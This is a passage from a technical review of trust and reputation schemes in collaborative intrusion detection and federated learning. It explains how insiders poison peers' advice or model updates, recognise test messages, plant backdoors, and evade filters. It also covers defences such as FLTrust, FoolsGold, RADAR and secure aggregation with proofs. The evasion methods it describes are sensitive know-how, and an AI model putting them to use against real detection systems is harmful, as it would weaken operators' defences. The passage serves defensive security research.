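| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh identity | Rejoins under a new name to escape a bad record | Newcomers start with low trust and serve a probation period |
| Sybil attack | Poses as many peers | A certificate authority issues one identity per user and machine, and each has to earn trust |
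| Betrayal | Earns trust, then gives false answers | Forgetting lowers trust quickly, and the system sends more tests |
| Collusion | Coordinates false answers among several peers | Each system relies on its own tests, so peers cannot vouch for one another |
| Alternation | Switches between truthful and false periods | Trust falls quickly and recovers slowly |

In simulations, a newcomer needed four to five days of good answers to reach a trust value of 0.8, compared with less than one day under an older scheme by Duma and colleagues. In a test of betrayal, a system had seven peers, one of which turned malicious after 50 honest days. The quality of the combined advice dropped sharply on the first day of the betrayal, then recovered faster than under the older scheme, which had no forgetting factor. An attacker who needs only one day to break in might still benefit from that drop.

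The alternation test used 15 peers, and the malicious ones gave false answers for two days in every eight. The system still detected intrusions well when 80 per cent of peers were malicious. But only peers with high expertise turned malicious, so the 80 per cent may refer to the five experts rather than all 15 peers.

Fung and colleagues did not simulate a Sybil attack. Their limit of one identity per machine would do little against an intruder who controls many machines, and they cite an estimate that attackers had compromised more than 10 per cent of Internet computers in 2009. Colluding peers that have each earned trust can also give the same false rating to one important request, and the scheme would exclude them only afterwards.

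### Giving false answers half the time

The simulated attackers were easy to catch because, while attacking, they gave the most harmful answer they could to every question. In *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2016) tested what they called a random poisoning attack, in which attackers gave false answers at random, half the time.

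Their simulated network had 20 nodes (individual detection systems), three of which turned malicious on day 45. When these three always gave false answers, their trust scores soon fell below the threshold of 0.8. When they gave false answers at random half the time, two never fell below the threshold, and the third fell below it for several days but recovered. The researchers repeated the random attack on a real network of 25 nodes in an information centre, and none of the three attackers fell below 0.8.

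These results probably depend on lenient scoring. An attacker that cannot recognise tests should fail about half of them. Meng and colleagues used a simpler formula than the Dirichlet one. Their formula essentially averages a peer's scores, giving older replies less weight. A peer that answers half its tests falsely can keep an average of 0.8 only if its false answers score at least 0.6. In the two-level example, its trust would settle around 0.5. Stricter scoring would make this attack much easier to catch, but it would also exclude more honest peers that make mistakes.

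### Recognising the tests

Stricter scoring does not help if attackers can recognise the tests. In *PMFA*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2016) introduced the passive message fingerprint attack, in which malicious nodes work together to identify real requests from the messages they receive. A system probably sends the same real request to several peers but tests each one separately, so matching messages would reveal which requests are real. In simulated and real networks, the attackers gave false answers to real requests and remained trusted.

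Under this attack, a peer could pass every test and keep a trust value of 1.0 while answering every real request falsely. The original design offers some protection because administrators check the outcomes of real requests, but the later studies rely mainly on tests. Administrators also take time to investigate, and they may never look at an attack that everyone has rated harmless.

One remedy is to send tests in the same way as real requests. Li, Meng and colleagues call such tests honey challenges in *Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*. *Enhancing Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks against Insider Attacks via Trust Management* (2019), a doctoral thesis, found that honey challenges made networks more robust and that giving expert nodes more influence also helped to identify attackers. But Li and Kwok, in *Challenge-based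 collaborative intrusion detection networks under passive message fingerprint attack*, found that the attack could still work against an improved way of sending tests.

### Treating peers differently

An attacker can also answer some peers truthfully and others falsely. Li, Meng and Kwok tested this "special on-off attack" in *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (2018), using a network where systems also consider their peers' reports about a node. If those reports conflict, the attacker may keep enough trust for other systems to continue relying on it.

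The simulation had 15 nodes. The target had six other peers, and the attacker answered four or three of them truthfully. If the attacker was a peer of the target, it always answered the target truthfully. The table shows how the target's trust in the attacker changed, again with a threshold of 0.8.

| Attacker's position | Truthful to four, false to two | Truthful to three, false to three |
|---|---|---|
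| Not a peer of the target | Below 0.8 after nearly 15 days, later above it again | Below 0.8 after 15 days and stayed there |
| A peer of the target | Mostly between 0.81 and 0.82 | Fell for 15 days, then moved around 0.8 |

The researchers then ran the attack on a company's network of 26 nodes, with similar results. When the attacker was a peer of the target and was truthful to four of the other peers, trust in the attacker never fell below the threshold.

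The attack exploits the shared reports. If each system relied only on its own tests, as Fung and colleagues proposed, the peers receiving false answers would soon exclude the attacker. The target would still trust the attacker, but would also still get truthful advice. The attacker could start giving the target false advice later, and the other peers would not have warned it. However, Fung and colleagues avoided such warnings because accepting them would let malicious peers discredit honest ones.

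### What happens to the final verdict

An attacker who keeps its trust above a threshold does harm only if its advice leads to wrong decisions. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards A Blockchain-based Framework for Challenge-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, measured error rates in a simulated network of 50 nodes. Under random poisoning, the combined advice missed 33.3 per cent of intrusions and raised false alarms in 34.8 per cent of harmless cases. Under the special on-off attack, the figures were 31.2 and 28.4 per cent. The study gives no error rates without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attackers caused.

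The researchers then had other nodes check each answer through a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards. Error rates fell to between 10.8 and 12.2 per cent. In a company network of 80 nodes, they fell from around 30 to around 10 per cent. The improvement probably came from having more nodes check each answer, which would not require a blockchain. The improvement depends on most of those nodes being honest, and the blockchain was only a proof of concept.

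### When a system learns from the advice

False advice can do more lasting damage if the system that receives it also learns from it. *Ataques de Envenenamento de Rótulos contra a Detecção de Zero-Day* (Siervo, Chessio and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which each node runs several classifiers. A node asks for advice when its classifiers disagree, when none has a good record on similar traffic, or when an event looks unlike anything it knows. The node then adds the event to its training data with the adviser's label and rebuilds its model. An adviser that is also unsure passes the request on, so one false label can enter the training data of every node along the chain.

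The experiment had three nodes and used data from a drone. The first node had trained on normal traffic and one kind of attack. Its test set contained 500 harmless samples and 500 samples of two attacks missing from its training data, false data injection and "evil twin" (a fake wireless access point). The other two nodes, which advised the first, had trained on these attacks.

| Advice | Accuracy | Attacks labelled benign, of 500 | Harmless samples flagged, of 500 |
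|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.8% | 480 | 32 |
| Honest | 97.7% | 0 | 1 |
| Half of it false | 58.3% | 281 | 116 |
| All of it false | 13.7% | 500 | 351 |

The node caught only 20 attacks alone, so entirely false advice made it miss only 20 more. Most of the fall in accuracy came from false alarms. When half the advice was false, the node caught 219 attacks but flagged more than three times as many harmless samples as it had alone. An operator might reasonably prefer that to no advice, if the false labels did not accumulate in the training data.

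These results are close to the worst case. The network had no trust scheme, and both advisers gave false answers in the reported results, so the first node had no honest adviser to compare them with. The description of the experiment, however, mentions one compromised node. Siervo and colleagues suggest reputation scores, consulting several advisers and holding back samples from training until there is more evidence, but leave these for future work.

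Tests would probably expose an adviser that gives false answers at random, but they could miss one that answers truthfully about familiar attacks and falsely about new ones. A node can only write tests if it knows the answers, yet it most needs advice about attacks it has never seen. Fung and colleagues suggest drawing some tests from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, which would provide fresher examples. Someone would still have to confirm the right answers before the examples became widely known.

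### How far the schemes have been tested

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Fung and colleagues left a real deployment for future work. In *Towards Trust-aware Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, Vasilomanolakis, Habib and colleagues compared their scheme with three others and described only simulated or virtual experiments for the four, ranging from 36 computers attacked by a worm to 500 sensors. They called for a common method of evaluation and noted that test messages add traffic, and that greater confidence in the trust values requires more of these messages. The scheme by Duma and colleagues avoids this traffic by learning only from past interactions, but it reacts more slowly when a trusted participant turns malicious.

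The trials on real networks of 25, 26 and 80 nodes are better evidence than simulations that the attacks work in practice. The researchers chose which nodes would turn malicious, so the results do not show how often real intruders would try these attacks. Wenjuan Li took part in all three studies, and each used a single organisation's network. Separate companies would have different equipment and more reason to withhold information, because a request for advice can reveal details of the sender's network. Fung and colleagues let a system remove such details before consulting less trusted peers, but an honest peer would then have less information and might give a worse answer, which would further lower the system's trust in that peer.

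## Does weighting model updates by reputation work?

Weighting updates by reputation works well against participants that misbehave openly and repeatedly. It works much less well against attackers that keep their scores high, and few schemes have been tested against an attacker designed to do that. In advice networks, each system scores its peers with test questions. A coordinator has no such questions for model updates, but it can use its own clean data, similarities between participants, participants' tests of each other's models, or how well an update matches other participants' updates and the sender's earlier ones.

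Reputation lets the coordinator combine evidence about each site across rounds. A shift of half a standard deviation is too small to detect in a single round, but over 100 rounds it adds up to about five times what random variation would. But an honest site with unusual data also deviates in the same direction every round, so it stands out too.

The coordinator can also reduce a doubtful participant's weight instead of accepting or rejecting its update outright:

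$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k r_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k r_k\, n_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is participant $k$'s reputation score, $n_k$ is the size of its data and $u_k$ is its update. Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data. If eight have a score of 1 and two hostile ones have 0.1, the hostile pair's share of the total weight falls from 20 to 2.4 per cent. An attacker could still cancel this reduction by sending a much longer update, so the coordinator also needs to limit the length of updates.

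### Comparing updates with clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the coordinator a root dataset of about 100 examples. In each round it trains the current model on them, which produces a reference update $r$. A participant's trust score $T_i$ is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The coordinator rescales every update to the length of $r$ and takes a weighted average:

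$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(u_i, r)\bigr) \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0), two honest participants send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, −0.9), and an attacker sends (6, 8). A plain average gives (2.67, 2.57). FLTrust shortens the attacker's update to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a trust score of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for each honest update. The weighted average is (0.75, 0.22), fairly close to the (0.8, 0) FLTrust would give without the attacker.

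Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one dataset of phone sensor readings, usually with a fifth of the participants hostile. On small colour photographs, FLTrust's error rate was 18 per cent without an attack and at most 20 per cent with one, compared with 16 per cent for FedAvg when all participants were honest. In one attack, designed specifically against FLTrust, the attackers knew the reference and every participant's updates. FLTrust withstood this attack with 40 to 60 per cent of participants hostile, depending on the dataset.

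The attack designed for FLTrust was meant only to ruin the model. The one backdoor in the tests relied on greatly enlarging its updates, which the rescaling step reverses, and it succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. A less conspicuous backdoor would be a harder test, since the backdoors in the oilfield study got past a similar filter.

FLTrust also depends on the root dataset resembling the participants' data. Cao and colleagues drew more and more of it from a single class and measured the error rate on the colour photographs, which have ten classes:

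| Share of root dataset from one class | Error, no attack | Error, attack designed for FLTrust |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (representative) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

An error rate of 90 per cent is no better than guessing. Rare attacks are a problem even if the root dataset is otherwise good. If one site's update only changes weights for a botnet missing from the root dataset, the update may be at right angles to the reference and receive a trust score of zero. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset.

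*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) criticises FLTrust for treating each round independently, so a participant caught in one round carries no penalty into the next.

### Penalising participants that look alike

FoolsGold needs no clean data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoned that Sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest ones do. (Clement Fung is not the Fung who worked on advice networks.) The coordinator adds up each participant's past updates to get a total $H_i$, and bases its weight on its closest resemblance to anyone else:

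$$H_i = \sum_t u_i^t \qquad\qquad \alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

If two Sybils' summed updates have a cosine similarity of 0.95, FoolsGold first gives each a weight of 0.05. An honest participant whose closest match has a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.8. FoolsGold then rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1, so in this case the Sybils end up with 0 and the honest participant with 1. It also reduces the penalty for an honest participant that happens to resemble a Sybil.

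The defence stopped 990 Sybils from overpowering ten honest participants on handwritten digits. It also worked on KDDCup99, an old collection of network intrusion data, when attackers relabelled five kinds of attack as normal traffic at once. In the main experiments, each honest participant held all the examples of one class, which made honest updates easy to tell apart. The defence also ran without the history of past updates in those experiments. In a separate test with very noisy updates, using the history stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded.

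FoolsGold does little against a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's. In one test on the intrusion data, it wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding multi-Krum to catch single attackers.

The tests also included attackers who knew how the score was calculated. Pairs of Sybils added noise that made their updates look different but cancelled out in the sum. The coordinator could counter this by comparing only the parts of each update that matter most to the model's decisions. Another group of Sybils measured the similarity of its own updates and sent poison only when it was low. This attack could succeed if the group set a strict enough similarity limit, but it needed at least ten Sybils for every honest participant holding the correct labels. An attacker therefore needs far fewer Sybils when only one site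 has seen a given threat than when many have.

### Letting participants test each other's models

RADAR was built for organisations that train an intrusion detector together. Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues, in *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée*, argue that no single root dataset can represent members with very different networks. RADAR asks the members to judge instead:

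1. The coordinator sends every participant's model to all the others.
2. Each participant tests the models on its own data and returns the scores.
3. The coordinator groups participants that gave similar scores, and builds a separate model for each group.
4. Within a group, it turns the scores into reputations and weights the models accordingly.

The reputation step uses a Dirichlet distribution and gives old scores less weight over time, much like the trust schemes for advice networks. To discourage collusion, it gives more weight to ratings that agree with the rest of the group's. The number of tests grows with the square of the federation's size, from about 100 per round for ten companies to 10,000 for a hundred.

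The experiments combined four public collections of network flows (CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15), each representing a different kind of network. The attackers mislabelled their data. The table gives the attack success rate when they targeted one class, which is the share of that class the detector missed. "Minority" and "majority" refer to the attackers' share of their own group. In the minority example that Busnel and colleagues plot, two of the five members were attackers. The last column shows results for FedAvg applied separately to perfectly chosen groups.

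| Attackers | RADAR | FoolsGold | FedAvg | FedAvg in ideal groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 0.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Colluding minority | 0.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 53.4% |
| Colluding majority | 73.4% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |

FoolsGold did badly against the lone attacker because it treated honest participants with similar traffic as Sybils and gave more weight to the attacker, who differed from them. Even without an attack, its average accuracy was 55.0 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for RADAR.

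RADAR's reputation step favours the majority within a group, so it protected the model when attackers were a minority but helped them when they were the majority. In that second case, the attack succeeded more often than under plain averaging in ideal groups, presumably because honest members lost weight. Grouping also helped the attackers, since FedAvg across the whole federation diluted their influence. RADAR's average accuracy was still 98.3 per cent, so the damage would not have been visible from that figure alone.

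Cruder attacks, spread across all classes, succeeded at most 0.1 per cent of the time, because the attackers' scores differed enough for the coordinator to put them in a group of their own. RADAR quickly reduced the weight of attackers who began honestly and then poisoned more and more of their data, and slowly restored the weight of those who stopped. The scenarios vary how attackers poison their data, but Busnel and colleagues report no test of an attacker who designs its ratings to manipulate the reputations.

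### Two recent schemes

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores for each participant, based on how closely its update matches its own past updates, how far the update lies from the others in the round, and how regularly the participant takes part and responds. The coordinator clips long updates, reduces the weight of suspicious participants and excludes the worst.

When 20 of 100 participants were hostile, accuracy on small colour photographs was 87.5 per cent under label flipping and 87.0 per cent when attackers alternated between honest and harmful updates. Under Baruch and colleagues' 2019 attack, which keeps every shift within the normal spread of updates, accuracy was 29.3 per cent on the photographs and 22.6 per cent on pictures of house numbers. Younesi and colleagues designed an attack that imitates honest updates while adding a small, steady drift, and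 under it accuracy was 71.5 and 51.1 per cent respectively. The paper elsewhere reports almost the same numbers as scores for detecting attackers, so it is unclear whether they measure accuracy or detection. On either reading, the defence largely failed against the 2019 attack on the harder datasets.

The first score may be part of the reason, because a participant that has pushed in the same harmful direction since the start matches its own past very well. Younesi and colleagues tested only images and left backdoors for future work. Their imitating attackers were built to evade filters in general, and the paper describes no attack tailored to all three scores.

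TW-Fed is closer to a working intrusion detector. AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, designed it for hospital gateways that watch the traffic of devices such as infusion pumps. Each gateway sends the coordinator a sketch of its update, which compresses about 120,000 numbers into 1,024. The coordinator takes the median of the sketches and calculates the cosine $s$ between it and each gateway's sketch. Trust $\tau$ then changes slowly:

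$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\tau + \frac{0.1}{1 + e^{-12(s - 0.1)}}$$

The researchers simulated 20 gateways using normal traffic and three kinds of attack from a public dataset of medical-device traffic. With 30 per cent of participants hostile, a backdoor succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time under FedAvg, 21.3 per cent under Krum and 6.8 per cent under TW-Fed. When the attackers instead relabelled all their attack traffic as benign, accuracy was 82.1 per cent under FedAvg and 97.1 per cent under TW-Fed. FedAvg's accuracy was little better than the 80 per cent a detector would score by never raising an alarm, because four-fifths of the test flows were benign.

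These are strong results against attackers who ignore the defence. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues say that an attacker who imitates the direction of the median sketch, or a group of Sybils, might get past the defence, but they tested neither. TW-Fed also encrypts the full updates, so each gateway has to apply its own trust weight before sending. A hostile gateway could skip that step, and the coordinator would have no way to check.

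### Patient attackers and honest losers

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker can also earn trust before it attacks. If a fully trusted gateway turns hostile and has a cosine of −0.2 in every round, TW-Fed's formula still gives it a trust value of 0.60 after five rounds and 0.37 after ten. In the experiments, the trust values of hostile gateways typically fell below 0.15 within 12 to 18 rounds. Model replacement needs only one round, and TW-Fed's formula does not limit the length of an update.

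Making trust harder to gain than to lose helps, but it still allows occasional attacks. FLARE adds 0.05 to a participant's reputation after a good round and subtracts 0.15 after a bad one. Under this rule alone, reputation stays level on average when a quarter of rounds are bad. The alternating attackers in the tests misbehaved in 30 per cent of rounds, slightly too often to keep their reputation. At 20 per cent, they would have gained reputation on average even if the coordinator had detected every attack.

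*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* points out that when participants rate each other, colluders can give each other high ratings. RADAR discounts ratings that disagree with the majority, but this helps only while the majority is honest. It could also discount an honest site whose data support a different verdict.

Honest participants can lose reputation for failures they didn't cause. The scheme in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) lowers the reputation of everyone who trained in a failed round and restores it over successful rounds. If a failure multiplies reputation by 0.8 and a success by 1.05, an honest participant needs five successes to recover from one failure. This can work when the coordinator draws a different sample each round, because attackers will be present in more of the failed rounds than honest participants will. In a federation of ten companies that all train every round,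 everyone's reputation would rise and fall together, so the scores couldn't identify the attackers.

The starting score involves a similar compromise. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts everyone at the maximum, which is fair to honest newcomers but lets an excluded attacker return under a new name with full influence. FLARE starts everyone at 0.5 and assumes that nobody can forge an identity. That assumption is reasonable for companies that have signed a contract, and a newcomer among them has less influence only for a while.

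Weighting by reputation may permanently disadvantage a site with rare traffic. Multi-Krum still accepted atypical sites in some rounds of the oilfield study, but a reputation score based on agreement with most other sites could fall in every round, until the site's updates had almost no weight.

### Removing the damage after exclusion

Excluding an attacker prevents further poisoned updates but leaves its earlier ones in the model. The coordinator cannot simply subtract them, because honest participants calculated their later updates from the poisoned model.

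*Fast, Private, and Protected* returns to a saved copy of the model when selected participants find that a training round has made the model worse. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged would not trigger this recovery, and by the time someone notices the backdoor, every recent copy may be poisoned.

The coordinator then needs to know who planted the backdoor, and when. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from an input that the finished model got wrong, such as a botnet flow that raised no alarm. They estimate how far each participant's updates pushed the model towards that mistake and add up the effects over saved rounds. The coordinator must keep individual updates, which would take up only about 0.7 gigabytes for a model the size of TW-Fed's with 16 participants in each of 100 rounds.

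Once the coordinator knows the culprits, the surest repair is to retrain from the beginning without them, but every honest participant has to repeat its work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces that work by estimating what each honest participant would have sent if the attackers had never taken part:

$$\hat{u}_k^t = u_k^t + H_k^t\,(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$$

Here $u_k^t$ is the update that participant $k$ originally sent in round $t$, $w_t$ is the poisoned model it started from and $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model in the same round. $H_k^t$ describes how the participant's update changes as the model changes, and the coordinator estimates it from the stored history. Suppose a participant sent 0.4 when a model parameter was 2.0, the recovered value is 1.5, and the participant's update shrinks by 0.5 for each unit the parameter rises. The estimated update is 0.4 + (−0.5)(−0.5)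 = 0.65. Errors build up, so the coordinator asks for real updates in the first and last rounds, periodically in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) saves storage and time by keeping only the more informative updates and restarting from an earlier model that the attack had barely affected.

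These repairs depend on identifying the attackers, because a replay that includes an undetected attacker's updates will poison the model again. The attack on DÏoT is harder to undo because honest gateways recorded the poisoned traffic. Their operators would have to find and delete the recordings from infected devices before retraining, or the new model would learn the same mistake.

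## Does hiding updates for privacy also hide poisoning?

Hiding updates also hides poisoning, unless the federation adds a way to check updates that the coordinator cannot read. Existing checks can stop a participant from sending an enormous update, but they are much less effective against a small backdoor.

### What an update reveals

Participants don't share their traffic, but their updates reveal something about it. In *PVBRF-ID*, the study of ten simulated oilfield sites, the researchers tried to infer each site's mix of traffic from the output layer's biases in its updates. There is one bias for each class of traffic, and training tends to raise it for classes that the site sees often. The class most over-represented at a site was among the researchers' top three guesses 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A coordinator that reads the updates can therefore learn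 which attacks a company has suffered.

### How random masks cancel

Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues introduced for federated learning in 2017, lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Participant $i$ then sends:

$$y_i = u_i + r_i \pmod q \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i r_i = 0 \pmod q$$

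Here $u_i$ is the update, $r_i$ is the participant's total mask, and "mod $q$" means that the arithmetic wraps round at $q$, as a clock does at 12. Suppose $q$ is 1,000, and participants A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 4. A and B share the mask 830, A and C share 412, and B and C share 655.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | +830, +412 | 247 |
| B | 7 | −830, +655 | 832 |
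| C | 4 | −412, −655 | 937 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 2,016, which wraps to 16 |

Each number sent looks random, but the total is correct. If C disconnects before sending, its masks can't cancel the other participants' masks, so real protocols let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing ones.

A and B can still work out C's update together by subtracting their own from the total, which matters more among three companies than among thousands of phones. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes two attacks that let a dishonest coordinator get around the masks and learn about individual participants' data, however many take part.

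### What the coordinator can no longer check

Suppose C is hostile and uses 300 as its update instead of 4. It now sends 233 instead of 937. Both look equally random, so the coordinator has no reason to suspect anything, but the total becomes 312.

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and most reputation schemes need the individual updates. A coordinator that sees only the sum can do little except average the updates. It also has no stored individual updates, which it would need to trace a backdoor to the participant who planted it.

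### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) used such proofs to enforce the size limits of norm clipping on hidden updates. Each participant sends a commitment to its update, which hides the update and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed update is within the limit. The coordinator discards any update whose proof fails.

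The proof has to cover every number in the update as well as its length, because the arithmetic wraps round. In the example, an update of 500 has a square of 250,000, which wraps to 0. If the proof covered only the length, a participant could pass off a huge update as one of length zero.

The coordinator can ask participants how long their updates are and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Nobody verifies the answers, but a few false ones barely move the median.

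RoFL protects privacy even against a coordinator that breaks the rules, but it relies on the coordinator to check the proofs honestly. It also adds a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update of 262,000 numbers, producing the proof of length took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slower one. The coordinator spent about 20 seconds checking each participant's proof, and each upload grew from about 1 megabyte to 75.

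Lycklama and colleagues found two ways to reduce the overhead. A participant can train a compressed version of the model, or the coordinator can limit the individual numbers in an update instead of its overall length and check a random selection of them. The table gives results for 48 participants training a photograph classifier with 273,000 parameters. The researchers extrapolated the results for the full check of overall length from smaller runs.

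| Check on hidden updates | Time per round | Data sent, relative to no check | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21 s | 1 | 86% |
| Length, full update | 2,250 s | 36 | 85% |
| Length, compressed update | 208 s | 5 | 82% |
| Individual numbers, random selection | 131 s | 24 | 85% |

Random checks work because the coordinator chooses which numbers to inspect after the participants have committed to them. With the settings in the table, an attacker who exceeds the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of the numbers has at most a one in 100 million chance of escaping detection. An attacker who exceeds it in only a few numbers might escape detection, though Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

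A hostile participant can also use masks that do not cancel out. RoFL's coordinator detects this from the sum of the masks, abandons the round and tries again with other participants. A federation of ten companies has no spare participants, so one hostile member might be able to stall training.

### Letting participants check each other

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), participants check each other's updates. Each participant splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into pieces, then sends one piece to each of the others. If the system is set to tolerate two hostile participants, any three pieces are enough to reconstruct the update and proof, but any two reveal nothing about them. The spare pieces let the coordinator correct for participants that lie about theirs. The coordinator then removes invalid updates and continues with the rest, so an attacker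 cannot halt training by sending an invalid update.

EIFFeL can enforce any test that checks one update at a time and can be written as a public arithmetic formula. This includes tests whose settings come from a root dataset, but not the median or Krum, which compare participants with each other. EIFFeL requires that fewer than about a third of the participants be hostile, so it tolerates at most two in a federation of ten.

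With 100 participants, ten of them hostile, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, but the default update in the performance tests had only 1,000 numbers. Each participant's work grows in proportion to the size of the model and roughly with the square of the number of participants, so the scheme suits small federations better.

### Splitting updates between two servers

Two servers can check updates more efficiently if they do not pool the data they receive. A participant with an update of 5 might send 730 to one server and 275 to the other. Each share is random on its own, but together they add up to 1,005, which becomes 5 because the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000.

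Prio, a 2017 system by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, introduced this approach to checking. The participant also splits a proof that its input is valid among the servers, which verify the proof by exchanging short summaries. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that this type of proof is about a thousand times faster than a widely used general-purpose type. Privacy requires at least one honest server, but the servers are sure to catch an invalid input only if all of them are honest.

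ELSA also has two servers check updates, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes it as efficient even when bandwidth is tight, unlike RoFL, EIFFeL and Prio. FLOD checks more than an update's size. Its servers reduce each update to a binary string, compare it with an update from a root dataset, and reveal only the weighted total. Both servers must follow the protocol, and they must compute the comparison jointly on data that neither can read. *PVBRF-ID* points out that FLOD was tested against random noise and label flipping on images, not against an attack designed to pass the comparison.

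*PVBRF-ID* applies the idea to intrusion detection. Each site splits its update between two servers and publishes commitments to the shares. The servers jointly test the update's length and its direction relative to a root dataset, and learn only whether it passes. Each server adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the two totals together give the combined update. Anyone can check those totals against the commitments, so a server cannot drop an accepted site without being detected. For ten sites and a model of 2,319 parameters, this took 1.72 megabytes of traffic per round, about 19 times the upload of plain FedAvg. The researchers assumed that four components work and did not build them: the secret comparison that decides whether an update passes, the proofs that each number is in range, the supply of random numbers for the joint calculations, and the clipping and noise applied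 to hidden updates.

The true total is probably higher, because this one includes only a placeholder for the comparison and omits the range proofs, which take most of the computing time in RoFL. The public check also doesn't show that the servers made the right decision about each site, so a server that cheats during the test could get an honest site rejected. The decisions can also leak information, because a tight length limit mostly rejects sites with unusual traffic.

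The two servers can read every update if they combine their shares, so they need independent operators. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a company such as Meta, which would need another company willing to do half the work. Lycklama and colleagues heard from industry that organisations had struggled to arrange it even with an outside non-profit. A federation of companies may find it easier, since two members, or a member and a regulator, could run one server each. *PVBRF-ID* suggests the operator's own security centre and a contractor, but a contractor that depends on the operator for work is a weak guarantee of independence.

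A federation can also run a robust aggregation rule on hidden updates, which allows comparisons between participants that size proofs cannot provide. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) converts several such rules into protocols that participants run without a central server. For one rule, with 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, the aggregation step took about 46 seconds of processor time per round.

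### Trusted hardware and trusted auditors

Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. Participants could encrypt their updates for a program in that area, which would decrypt them, apply Krum or the median and release only the result. The processor can certify which program it is running, so participants can confirm it is the agreed one. They have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can extract data from the chip. The calculations use ordinary numbers, which avoids most of the computation that cryptographic proofs require, but the coordinator needs suitable hardware. *SecureDyn-FL* treats this hardware dependence as a practical limitation of TrustFL, an earlier framework.

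*SecureDyn-FL* claims to combine secure aggregation with an audit of every update. Participants encrypt their updates, and an auditor sorts them into statistical clusters, measures how far each is from the centre of its cluster, and checks whether that distance has changed since the previous round. The auditor then accepts, down-weights or rejects each update.

The paper does not explain how the auditor calculates these distances from encrypted updates. Its main encryption method lets anyone add encrypted numbers or multiply them by a known constant, but the distances also require multiplying encrypted numbers together. Elsewhere the paper names CKKS, an encryption method that allows this. The paper's privacy proof relies on a one-time pad, which would make the distances meaningless until someone removed it.

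The auditor also generates every participant's private key, so it could decrypt the updates. The most plausible reading is that it does, although the paper states that the auditor learns nothing about them. On that reading, *SecureDyn-FL* uses encryption to hide updates from the server but lets the auditor read them all. Companies that already trust a common security provider may accept this, but it moves the privacy problem to the auditor without solving it.

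The experiments do not settle this question. An attacker who tried to tell whether a given record was in the training data was right 82 per cent of the time under FedAvg and 51 per cent under *SecureDyn-FL*, which is close to guessing. That test measures what the server can learn, not what the auditor can learn. The audit did filter out crude attacks, but a filter that reads the updates could do the same. On N-BaIoT, where half of the 20 participants had only benign traffic, attackers who enlarged their updates reduced FedAvg's accuracy to 46 per cent, while *SecureDyn-FL* stayed at 98 per cent.

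The encryption may also be slow. At the longest key length tested, one encryption took 0.098 seconds. If participants encrypt each number separately, encrypting even the small oilfield model would take each of them nearly four minutes per round.

### What a valid proof cannot show

A proof of size shows that an update is small, but it doesn't show that the participant trained it on honest data. Under EIFFeL's stated guarantee, the total contains every honest update and may also contain hostile ones that pass the test.

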